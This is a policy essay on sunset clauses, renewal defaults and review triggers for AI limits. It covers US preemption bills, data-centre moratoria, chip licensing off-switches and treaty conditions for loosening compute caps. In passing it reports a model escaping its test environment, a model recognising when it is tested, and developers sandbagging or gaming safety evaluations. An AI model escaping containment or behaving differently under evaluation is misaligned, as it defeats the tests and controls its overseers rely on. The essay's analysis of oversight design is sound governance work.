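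Ending the federal duties and the freeze on state laws on the same day gives both companies and safety advocates a reason to return to Congress, because companies would lose the freeze and advocates would lose the audits. If the duties expired first, companies would keep the freeze while owing the federal government very little.

How much reason companies have to support renewal depends on what the states would do after a lapse. Companies would probably accept federal audits in exchange for another freeze if several states were ready with demanding laws, but they might prefer to let the whole arrangement lapse if the states had nothing ready. The freeze makes it more likely that states will have nothing ready, because they can't introduce and test new laws on AI development while it lasts. States that had kept their older laws on the books might be able to enforce them again, but those laws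 would by then be years out of date.

The draft puts a separate sunset clause in each of the three sections, so Congress could renew the freeze and let the audits lapse, even though all three clauses have the same end date. A clause that ended the freeze whenever the duties ended would protect the duties better.

States would lose their powers at once, but companies would have up to a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. Illinois has passed a law that requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If the freeze blocked that law, federal audits would replace the state ones, but they would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

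The late start would also limit what Congress could learn before it had to decide. If developers took the full year, there would be only four rounds of audits before the scheme expired, at months 12, 18, 24 and 30. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office in charge of the scheme, would report to Congress every year from January 2028. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, the first report would have been due just as the first audits began, leaving Congress with only one annual report informed by audits before the scheme expired at the end of 2029.

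The permanent part of the draft protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law on AI, but it would lose much of its effect once the duties lapse. While the duties last, it covers an employee who reveals that a company is ignoring its own safety plan. After they lapse, ignoring the plan would no longer break that law, and the employee might lose the protection.

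### Arguments for and against the three-year term

The sponsors' main argument for the end date is the one Hamilton made about army appropriations. Trahan's office describes the end date as "forcing Congress to remain engaged" and to look again at court rulings and changes in the technology. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the freeze itself by warning of falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

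The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about the speed of adoption. The three-year freeze in the draft would presumably bring in much less, so the estimate better supports a long freeze.

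Critics object much more to the freeze than to the federal duties. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft would turn the floor that state laws now provide into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so many state laws.

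The end date only partly addresses these objections. The states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing, but they would still be unable to use them for three years. Fiefia withdrew a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the next session. The freeze would probably have blocked such a law until 2029 or later.

### What became of the draft

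Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) describes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026.

The new bill would take less power from the states. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary gives no end date for this limit or for the federal duties. But Keith reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in the bill as late as December. Without an end date, the audits wouldn't lapse if Congress did nothing, but the states would get their powers back only if Congress voted to return them.

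The FRONTIER Act does put short end dates on one type of order. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop developing or using a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. The secretary would also have to lift an order early once the developer had met its conditions or the risk had passed. These rules make it hard to extend an order out of habit, but an order could also lapse while the danger remained if officials failed to make a new finding within 90 days.

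In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the whole House in December. Instead, Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that the new version would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does, and that Trahan had not released the full text ten days later. An end date on the federal limit would matter much less to states if they could go further than Congress at any time. They would still have to settle who decides whether a state law is more protective.

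Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 die when the current Congress ends. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the November elections and will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Rebecca Kern, a journalist who covers the negotiations, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could now push for stronger safeguards instead of accepting the current compromise. A three-year sunset carries the same uncertainty, because it would leave renewal to a Congress that voters haven't elected yet, and neither side could know in 2026 whether that Congress would support renewal.

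Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed putting the end date on AI companies' permission to operate instead of on the rules. Her National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years, and companies worth $1 billion or more would also need approval from Congress. The companies would have to persuade the government to act, as the French police did. But the government might find it very hard to refuse renewal to a company that millions of people depend on.

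States have also put end dates on AI laws. Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 required businesses to disclose some uses of generative AI and created an office to test rules with companies. The act was due to expire on 1 May 2025. That March, legislators extended it to 1 July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duties, so that most businesses must disclose AI use only when a customer clearly asks. One extension is too few to show that repeated renewals are making a temporary law permanent, and legislators at least revised the law when they renewed it.

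### Pauses on building data centres

Temporary limits on data centres restrict the supply of computing power, although the councils that impose them usually worry more about electricity bills, water and noise than about AI. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped new data centres for a year. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a 100-day halt in July 2025 and then extended it into June 2026. Maine's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 to halt large data centres statewide until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

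A halt of this kind often gives officials time to write permanent rules, as it did in three older cases abroad. Amsterdam and a neighbouring municipality stopped new data centres in July 2019, and a year later they replaced the halt with limits on where companies could build and how much power they could use. In 2022 the Dutch government imposed a nine-month national halt on the largest data centres, and it later confined them to two areas in the north of the country. Singapore held back new data centres from 2019 until early 2022, then began to admit a few that met strict efficiency standards. All three halts ended, but the authorities kept part of the restriction. This is a ratchet effect, though the authorities chose the permanent rules openly instead of repeatedly renewing a temporary one.

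California limits how long its cities and counties can keep such a halt in place. An emergency halt on a type of building lasts 45 days. The council can extend it twice, for a total of two years, and each vote needs a four-fifths majority. Ten days before each expiry date, the council must publish a report on what it has done about the problem that led to the halt. After two years, it can't simply extend the halt again, even if it hasn't written permanent rules.

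Local halts are easier to check than a promise not to train a model, because neighbours can see whether anyone is building. But a developer that can't build in one county can often build in the next, so a halt may move the chips without reducing their number. A halt would slow AI development only if enough places adopted one at the same time, or if the developer had already secured land and a power connection that it couldn't quickly replace.

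## Renewal defaults: what happens if nobody acts

An emergency building moratorium in California ends unless the council votes to keep it, so its supporters have to find the votes. If it continued by default, its opponents would have to find the votes to end it. The default also affects what replaces a measure, because legislators compare any proposal with what they would get by rejecting it.

### The proposer and the fallback

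Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled votes in which one group, the agenda setter, writes the proposal and everyone else can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback that the setter didn't choose takes effect. The worse that fallback is for the voters, the more the setter can ask for.

One example is a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible on replacing a bridge. Voters will turn down an expensive plan if the old bridge is sound, but they may approve a much bigger bridge than they want if the old one is falling apart. Oregon's school districts offered a possible test, because a district needed its voters' approval to spend more than a legal maximum based on its 1916 spending. If voters refused, the district got only that maximum, which in many districts was zero. The model predicts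 that, other things being equal, the districts with the lowest fallback would spend the most.

The same reasoning applies to an AI law that is about to expire. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no limits) to 10 (no frontier training), and the current law is at 5. The legislator with the deciding vote wants 4 and judges any other law only by how far it is from 4. A committee controls what comes to a vote and can make one proposal.

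If the law lapses to 0 when nobody acts, the fallback is four points from her preferred position of 4, so she will accept anything up to 8, which is equally far away. (The model assumes that she votes yes when she is indifferent.) If the law continues at 5, the fallback is only one point away, and she will accept only positions from 3 to 5.

| If nobody acts | A committee that wants 8 gets | A committee that wants 0 gets |
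|---|---|---|
| The law lapses to 0 | 8 | 0, by proposing nothing |
| The law continues at 5 | 5, by proposing nothing | 3 |

A lapse default strengthens whoever controls the agenda, whether they want a stricter law or a weaker one, although it is usually seen as helping people who dislike the law. Here it also lets a strict committee raise the law from 5 to 8, because the deciding legislator would rather have a law that is much too strict than none. The two committees' outcomes are eight points apart if the law lapses by default and two points apart if it continues by default.

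Legislators who don't know who will control the agenda in three years can protect themselves by choosing a fallback close to what most of them want now, but their preferences may change. If the law is set at 5 on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules, and an accident moves the deciding legislator's preference from 4 to 7, a committee that wants 0 can still block any tightening by doing nothing. The law then stays at 5 under a continuation default and disappears under a lapse default.

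Romer and Rosenthal applied their model to sunset legislation. Congress was considering a bill to make federal programmes seek new authority at least every five years, hoping to eliminate wasteful ones. They warned that the bill could instead strengthen agencies whose programmes Congress was unwilling to lose, especially if overworked committees stopped examining the agencies' proposals. For those programmes, they thought, a fallback above zero would control spending better. An AI regulator that drafted its own renewal bill could benefit in the same way, since legislators who feared having no regulator might accept more powers than they wanted to grant.

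The model assumes a single vote without bargaining. If other legislators can offer amendments, the outcome in the example is 4 whatever the default, because a majority prefers 4 to any alternative. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a setter who can make one proposal after another may get her favourite outcome whatever the initial default. This result requires policies with enough parts to trade against each other. An AI law has many such parts, including audits, fines and liability, so a moderate default may protect legislators less than the example suggests. However, a committee that waits until the last week before expiry may have time for only one proposal.

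### Other ways to write the default

The simplest default is for the law to lapse. Frazier says in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that automatic expiry without a review suits emergencies such as pandemics and natural disasters. If legislators want the option of an extension, they must decide what an evaluation should measure, how many votes an extension needs, and whether an extended law faces another review or becomes permanent. When the first extension makes a law permanent, its opponents have only one chance to let it lapse, so they have reason to put all their effort into that vote. Frazier also warns that a vague sunset clause leaves companies unsure whether a law will last long enough to be worth preparing for.

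#### Tacit continuation

The EU's AI Act uses the opposite default for powers it gives the European Commission. Under Article 97, the Commission can amend parts of the Act for five years from 1 August 2024. These powers renew for further five-year periods unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before a period ends. The Commission must report on the powers at least nine months before the period ends, which leaves about six months to read the report and object.

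Tacit continuation protects the Commission's powers from lapsing prematurely through inattention. There is good reason for this protection, because one of those powers lets the Commission change the training-compute threshold, now 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months and that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. If the Commission's power lapsed, the threshold would stay in force but go out of date.

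The powers can continue for decades without a vote. The Act partly makes up for this weakness by letting Parliament or the Council revoke them at any time, or block any single amendment that the Commission makes, but either step still requires one of them to act.

#### Renewal by supermajority

Requiring more than a simple majority for renewal makes overstay less likely and weakens a strict agenda setter. Suppose renewal takes three-fifths of the votes, and the last legislator whose vote the committee needs wants a strictness of 2. With a fallback of 0, she will accept nothing above 4, so a committee that wants 8 has to settle for 4. But a minority of just over two-fifths can end the law, even a useful one, or demand something in return for its votes.

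Some rules require a larger majority for later renewals than for the first. South Africa's constitution lets a majority of the National Assembly extend a state of emergency once, but any further extension needs 60%. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a steeper version, in which the requirement rises to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A rising threshold counteracts the habit and vested interests that make each renewal easier than the last. It suits dangers that fade, as most emergencies do. But if AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, a limit on it would get harder to renew as it became more necessary.

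#### A maximum number of renewals

A cap on renewals takes the decision away from legislators who can't bring themselves to end a measure. World Trade Organization rules similarly limit how long a country can protect an industry from a surge in imports. The protection can last four years, or eight with extensions, and the country must loosen it at regular intervals.

In 2018, the United States put a 30% tariff on imported solar panels under these rules and lowered it by five points a year to 15%. In 2022, it extended the tariff for four more years, starting at 14.75% and lowering the rate by only a quarter of a point a year. The tariff reached its eight-year limit in February 2026, but by then the government was charging other duties on panels from several large Southeast Asian suppliers. A government can respect a cap on renewals and still keep much of the restriction through a new measure.

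A cap on renewals can also make a commitment lapse too early, because it applies even when the danger is as great as ever. And if developers are holding back only because their rivals do, the last permitted renewal gives their cooperation a known end date, which is what makes agreements unravel in the two-developer game.

#### Loosening in steps

A limit that loosens gradually reduces the rush when it ends. Suppose a compute cap lasts three years and starts at what developers can use today, while their computing capacity doubles every six months. When the cap ends, they can use 64 times as much compute as the day before. If the cap doubles at the end of each of the first two years, the final jump is 16-fold.

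But developers can then use four times as much compute in the third year as they could under a constant cap. Each increase also happens on schedule unless someone acts to stop it, whether or not safety research has kept up, so a stepped limit has a renewal default at every step. Legislators could require a vote before each increase, but opponents of loosening could then keep the current limit by doing nothing.

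Frazier also describes sunrise clauses, under which a law by default doesn't take effect until the regulator has shown that it can enforce the law. Such a clause might have helped California's privacy agency, which fell behind on writing the rules it was supposed to enforce. But if the regulator never gets enough staff, the law never takes effect, so opponents could block it by keeping the regulator's budget small.

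### Who has the power to extend

Under Amodei's proposed federal law, a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" couldn't help improve future frontier models until a waiting period was over. As Lifland quotes the proposal, the wait would end automatically after "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", though a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Companies could use the model for safety work in the meantime, according to Diario TI. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and the company may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

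If the agency did nothing, each waiting period would end on schedule and the company could deploy the model. The law would remain in force and apply to the next model. These defaults make sense if the main worry is that officials will be slow, because a backlog at the agency wouldn't prolong the wait and Congress wouldn't have to keep renewing the law.

A lot would depend on the agency, because the initial wait gains only a few months. Lifland estimates that the wait, if applied from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that even small improvements to a model trigger the wait. Under Amodei's wording, a company might release a series of modestly improved models and argue that none was significantly more capable than the last. The agency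 would also need the power to decide whether a model was significantly more capable.

#### The objection that nobody checks the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). He objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but doesn't discuss the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects leading companies with large legal teams to end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers.

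The agenda-setter model supports the first part of this objection. The committee in the example needed the deciding legislator's vote, but an agency that can lengthen the wait at its own discretion needs nobody's vote, so it can set the length it prefers. It could also lengthen one company's wait but not its rival's. The leading American companies are so close together that an extra 60 days for one of them could decide which is ahead.

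David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had made a related complaint in August 2026 about proposals for an agency that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He predicted that models would wait in line for tests, and pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes years to approve new products.

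Sacks was describing a system in which a company can't proceed until the agency approves. The FDA uses that default for selling new drugs, but a company can generally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency objects. Amodei's waiting period resembles the rule for drug trials. It would turn into the queue that Sacks fears only if the agency routinely extended the wait because it hadn't finished its work.

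#### Possible replies

Amodei proposes a safeguard for a related power. He wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model, but only through "a well-defined administrative process". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers government power to letting companies judge their own risks.

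Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points, but asks who would audit companies' risk reports and decide whether they are good enough. State laws and lawsuits would help if an agency captured by the industry stopped extending waits that should be longer, but they wouldn't help a company whose wait the agency extends without good reason.

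American merger law handles that problem better. Companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by requesting more information, but generally only until 30 days after the companies supply it. After that, officials must go to court to stop the merger. An AI law could likewise allow one extension of fixed length, require written reasons for it, and make the agency persuade a judge if it wanted more time. The FRONTIER Act already does part of this by requiring a new finding each time one of its 90-day orders is renewed.

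Such limits are weaker in practice than on paper. Companies in merger cases often agree to wait longer to avoid provoking a lawsuit, and large investigations can take about a year. An AI developer that needed the same agency's goodwill for its next model would have a similar reason not to complain about a delay.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

A company could ignore a legal waiting period and hope nobody notices. Several researchers have proposed building the default into AI chips instead, so that a chip stops or slows down unless it regularly receives permission to run. They call this offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a constant internet connection.

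Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out a simple version that chipmakers could deliver by updating firmware, the basic software built into a chip:

1. The regulator issues a licence, a small file that names one chip and gives it an allowance, for example 10¹⁵ ticks of its internal clock. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, that lasts just under a week.
2. The regulator signs the file with a secret digital key. The chip uses a matching public key to check the signature, and also checks that the licence is meant for it and is new.
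3. The chip records the licence as used, starts working and subtracts each tick from the allowance.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The regulator can impose a pause by no longer issuing licences. It doesn't need to know where the chips are or send them a shutdown signal, which a thief could block.

A firmware lock may not withstand physical attacks on the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of tiny locks into the circuits themselves. Each lock controls an operation the chip needs, and its allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The lock generates a random number, and the regulator's licence is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse the licence. An attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand locks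 would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 proposal for temporary passwords on chips, allows for chips that continue at reduced capacity, rather than stopping completely, when a password expires. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip falls back to 1% of its performance. A hundred such chips could together do the work of one at full performance, which might keep an essential service running but would be of little use for training a frontier model.

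With licensed chips, the permission lapses if nobody acts, so the restriction continues. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "controllable pause button". But a fallback at the strict end of the scale gives an agenda setter as much power as one at the lax end. If failure to agree on renewal would shut down all licensed chips, the fallback is 10, six points from what the deciding legislator wants. She would accept any alternative, including no limits at all. The more damage a shutdown would do, the more pressure officials would face to approve every licence without close review.

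#### How close the technology is

Petrie estimated in 2024 that some existing chips could support the firmware version within a year. Judging by Nvidia's documents, the H100 already had the most important security features, such as a check that stops it from loading unauthorised firmware. Companies also sell products that work in a similar way. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

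In April 2026, Ansari classed built-in off-switches as technically plausible but still without working prototypes. He cites an estimate that comparable on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if work had started that month, they would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest. A three-year AI law passed in 2027 would expire before then.

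*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is getting chipmakers to adopt such mechanisms, not building them. Recent events in the US give this some support, although they concern chip tracking, which is easier. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its tracking technology, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

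On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version that gives the government up to a year to require security mechanisms for exported chips. Location signals or periodic inspections would both count. These mechanisms are meant to reveal whether someone has diverted a chip, not to stop the chip from working. *The Closing Window* (2026) would do both by requiring new chips to prove where they are in order to work.

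#### Who holds the keys, and what could go wrong

Whoever holds the signing key decides when a pause starts and ends. Petrie (2024) argues that the chipmaker probably shouldn't hold it, because it might not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer. The chipmaker could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved. In both papers, Petrie suggests dividing control among several parties, so that a thief or corrupt official can't issue licences alone. The parties could be separate regulators, or governments that had signed an agreement.

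Requiring more signatures makes a licence harder to forge but less likely to arrive on time. Suppose there are three key holders, and each independently fails to sign one time in 20, whether from a technical fault or a political dispute. If every licence needs all three signatures, 14% of licences won't arrive on time. If two are enough, the figure falls below 1%, but a thief needs to steal only two keys. Requiring all three also lets any one holder shut down the chips by refusing to sign. Ansari reports that nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs, and that researchers haven't settled what should happen when one of the parties doesn't respond.

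A thief with enough keys could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. It also suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips at once. But longer licences delay a pause. If licences last a month, some chips can run for a month after the regulator stops issuing new ones, and owners who have saved up licences can continue for longer.

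For countries that buy the chips, the greatest risk may be that the key holder refuses to renew licences for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a trade dispute. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown, because many states won't give others so much power over them. A government could promise to resume issuing licences when a pause ended, but once the chips were off, it might prefer to demand further concessions first. This time inconsistency also makes a promise to wait hard to believe.

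The regulator could make that promise more believable by signing licences in advance and giving them to a third party to release on the end date. This would work with the firmware design, in which a licence specifies only the chip and the licence's own serial number. It wouldn't work with the more secure 2025 design, which makes licences harder to hoard by requiring the chip to generate a random number before anyone can sign one.

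## Review triggers: ending a limit on a condition instead of a date

A regulator can make a pause end on the promised day by signing chip licences in advance, but the chips would then start up again even if safety research had made no progress. Anyone can check whether a date has arrived, but its arrival is no evidence about risk. A condition for ending the pause, such as better tools for monitoring AI models, can track the risk more closely, but people can disagree about whether developers have met it.

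A condition that is too easy to meet leads to a premature lapse, and one that nobody can meet makes the limit permanent.

### Seven ways to decide when a limit loosens

Finke compares conditions for relaxing a treaty that caps training compute and raises the cap in steps. Finke assumes the members are the NATO states and China. None of them can switch off another's chips, so a dissatisfied member can break the treaty.

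The comparison uses four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition captures whether the risks have been dealt with, even when companies try to satisfy its wording regardless of its purpose, or when someone wants to keep the cap after AI has become safe. Verifiability is whether all parties can tell when the condition has been met and trust the evidence. Preservation of sovereignty is whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

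| What loosens the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Nothing (no condition) | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
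| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one author's qualitative judgements. For a treaty with no condition, the author rates precedent as medium in the table but low in the paper's text.

A fixed time limit does badly on accuracy because developers can prepare for its end while they wait, and everyone who wants to influence the renewal vote knows when to lobby. If the treaty sets no condition for ending, it ends only if every member consents, so the cap is unlikely to end early but may outlast the danger. A right to withdraw after extraordinary events protects sovereignty, but states have disputed the legitimacy of past treaty withdrawals.

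A global project would let its members decide together how fast to go and how much to spend on safety. But if the cap could end only once a particular state joined the project, that state could keep the cap in force by staying out.

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. It is the only condition rated high for accuracy, though Finke calls measuring it an open problem. The paper therefore recommends imposing the cap first and letting a new organisation propose the conditions while the cap is in force.

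Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, but doesn't turn the ratings into scores. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and all four criteria matter equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, and preparedness gets 8. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness comes first with 23 points, ahead of absence of incidents with 21 and the fixed time limit with 19. So the preference for a condition over a date depends on how much more accuracy matters than the other criteria. Finke expects governments that take the danger very seriously to care less about the other three.

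### How a condition can be gamed

#### Absence of incidents

A legislature could set a limit to loosen after, say, two years without a serious AI accident. Companies would then have a reason to hide accidents. OpenAI explained publicly that it had paused training in September because a model had escaped its test environment. Under such a rule, that admission might have restarted the two-year period for the whole industry.

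People who want the limit to stay could do the reverse and stage an incident, as Finke points out. A staged incident might be hard to tell from an ordinary crime. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. With numbers like these, legislators would have to decide which incidents are serious enough to count, and when to blame the AI system rather than its user, owner or manufacturer. Finke's high rating for verifiability therefore looks generous.

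Even if companies report every accident, the count is weak evidence of how often rare disasters happen. If a type of accident happens once every two years on average, a given year has a 61% chance of passing without one. If companies hide half of these accidents, the chance of a year with none reported rises to 78%. To be 95% confident that such accidents happen less than once a decade, a regulator would have to watch for about 30 years without seeing one. This evidence would also come only from models built under the limit, while the decision is about the more powerful models that would follow.

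#### Expert consensus

A council of experts could weigh evidence that a simple count would miss, but whoever appoints its members can influence the result. Suppose a limit loosens if at least six of nine experts agree, and the field is evenly split. A randomly chosen panel has about a 25% chance of approving. If a government that wants to loosen the limit fills three of the seats with people certain to vote yes, the chance rises to about 66%. If opponents of loosening instead fill three seats with people certain to vote no, the chance falls below 2%.

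The wording of the question also matters. Finke considers asking a council to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years if development were unrestricted. A government that cared more about unemployment than the council did, or tolerated more risk, would feel that the council had taken over its decision. Asking about specific research problems leaves less room for such disagreements. For example, the council could require mathematical proofs that AI systems meet safety requirements. But many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach, so this condition could amount to a permanent ban.

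Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and the most promising ways to address them, but expects that their answers would currently contradict each other and show no clear majority.

#### Capability and safety tests

The choice of test can change the result, even though numbers make tests seem harder to dispute. In an experiment that Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. They often succeeded in individual cases, but none managed all ten. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded in all ten. The system would have met a condition based on the closed test, even though it failed the public one.

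A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a known test, which raises its score without making it equally safe elsewhere. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but a model may still recognise that somebody is testing it, as Astra did about half the time.

A developer may want its model to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model that can carry out a cyberattack unaided triggers a halt, the developer gains by testing it with poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions. A regulator who sees the model fail can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or the tester didn't try hard.

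### When good results lead to harder targets

Economists also use the term "ratchet effect" for the way good performance leads to higher targets, which is different from the tendency of temporary measures to become permanent. In planned economies, a factory that beat its production target usually got a higher one the next year, so its manager had a reason to hold output down. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled this tradeoff between a reward now and harder targets later.

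A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a regulator gives a company a reward b, such as faster approvals, for every point by which its safety score beats the target. The next target then moves up by a share λ of the difference. An extra point this year raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the company values each year at a fraction d of the one before, the extra point is worth only

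b × (1 − d)/(1 − d + dλ)

With d = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the company keeps 18% of the reward and uses the rest to meet the harder targets that its success has created.

An AI developer might find a way to cut successful attacks on its misuse filters to 1%. If the regulator then makes 1% the condition for training the next model, the developer would have done better to stop at 3% and keep the improvement in reserve. Unlike the political ratchet, which keeps a limit in place after the reason for it has gone, this ratchet gives developers a reason to hide the evidence that people need to decide whether the limit is still justified.

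The difficulty is that regulators can't promise not to use what they learn. Laffont and Tirole (1988) note that this lack of commitment is common in private organisations too, because contracts are costly to write and people can't easily foresee everything that might happen. A regulator could fix its targets for five years, but AI changes so fast that they might be useless by the third. It could also base the targets on the industry average. With five similar companies, each company's own result would then move the target only a fifth as much, and in the example above the company would keep 53% of its reward. This would work less well if the companies agreed to hold back.

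Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which employers could respond to high output by raising requirements or cutting pay. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but hardly at all when there was. An AI developer usually can't switch to a rival regulator. It does have to impress customers, though, so concealing its models' abilities from everyone would hurt its sales much more than concealing them only in the regulator's tests.

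### Thresholds that AI companies have proposed

Companies already use if-then commitments, which require them to have certain safeguards in place before going further if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*, Altman said in September 2026 that such frameworks had been useful for their time but focused mainly on finished models, not on how companies develop them. He wanted companies to make an explicit safety case, an evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe, before large reinforcement learning runs.

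A company that won't release a model without certain safeguards hasn't promised that those safeguards are enough. Finke urges companies to turn these necessary conditions for release into sufficient ones, which the parties to a treaty could then use to decide when to loosen a cap.

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* raised the possibility of an agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, but it didn't propose a way to measure capability.

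#### Pachocki's perplexity limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure on 22 November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommends tracking perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens, the usual formula is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is customary, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

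Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

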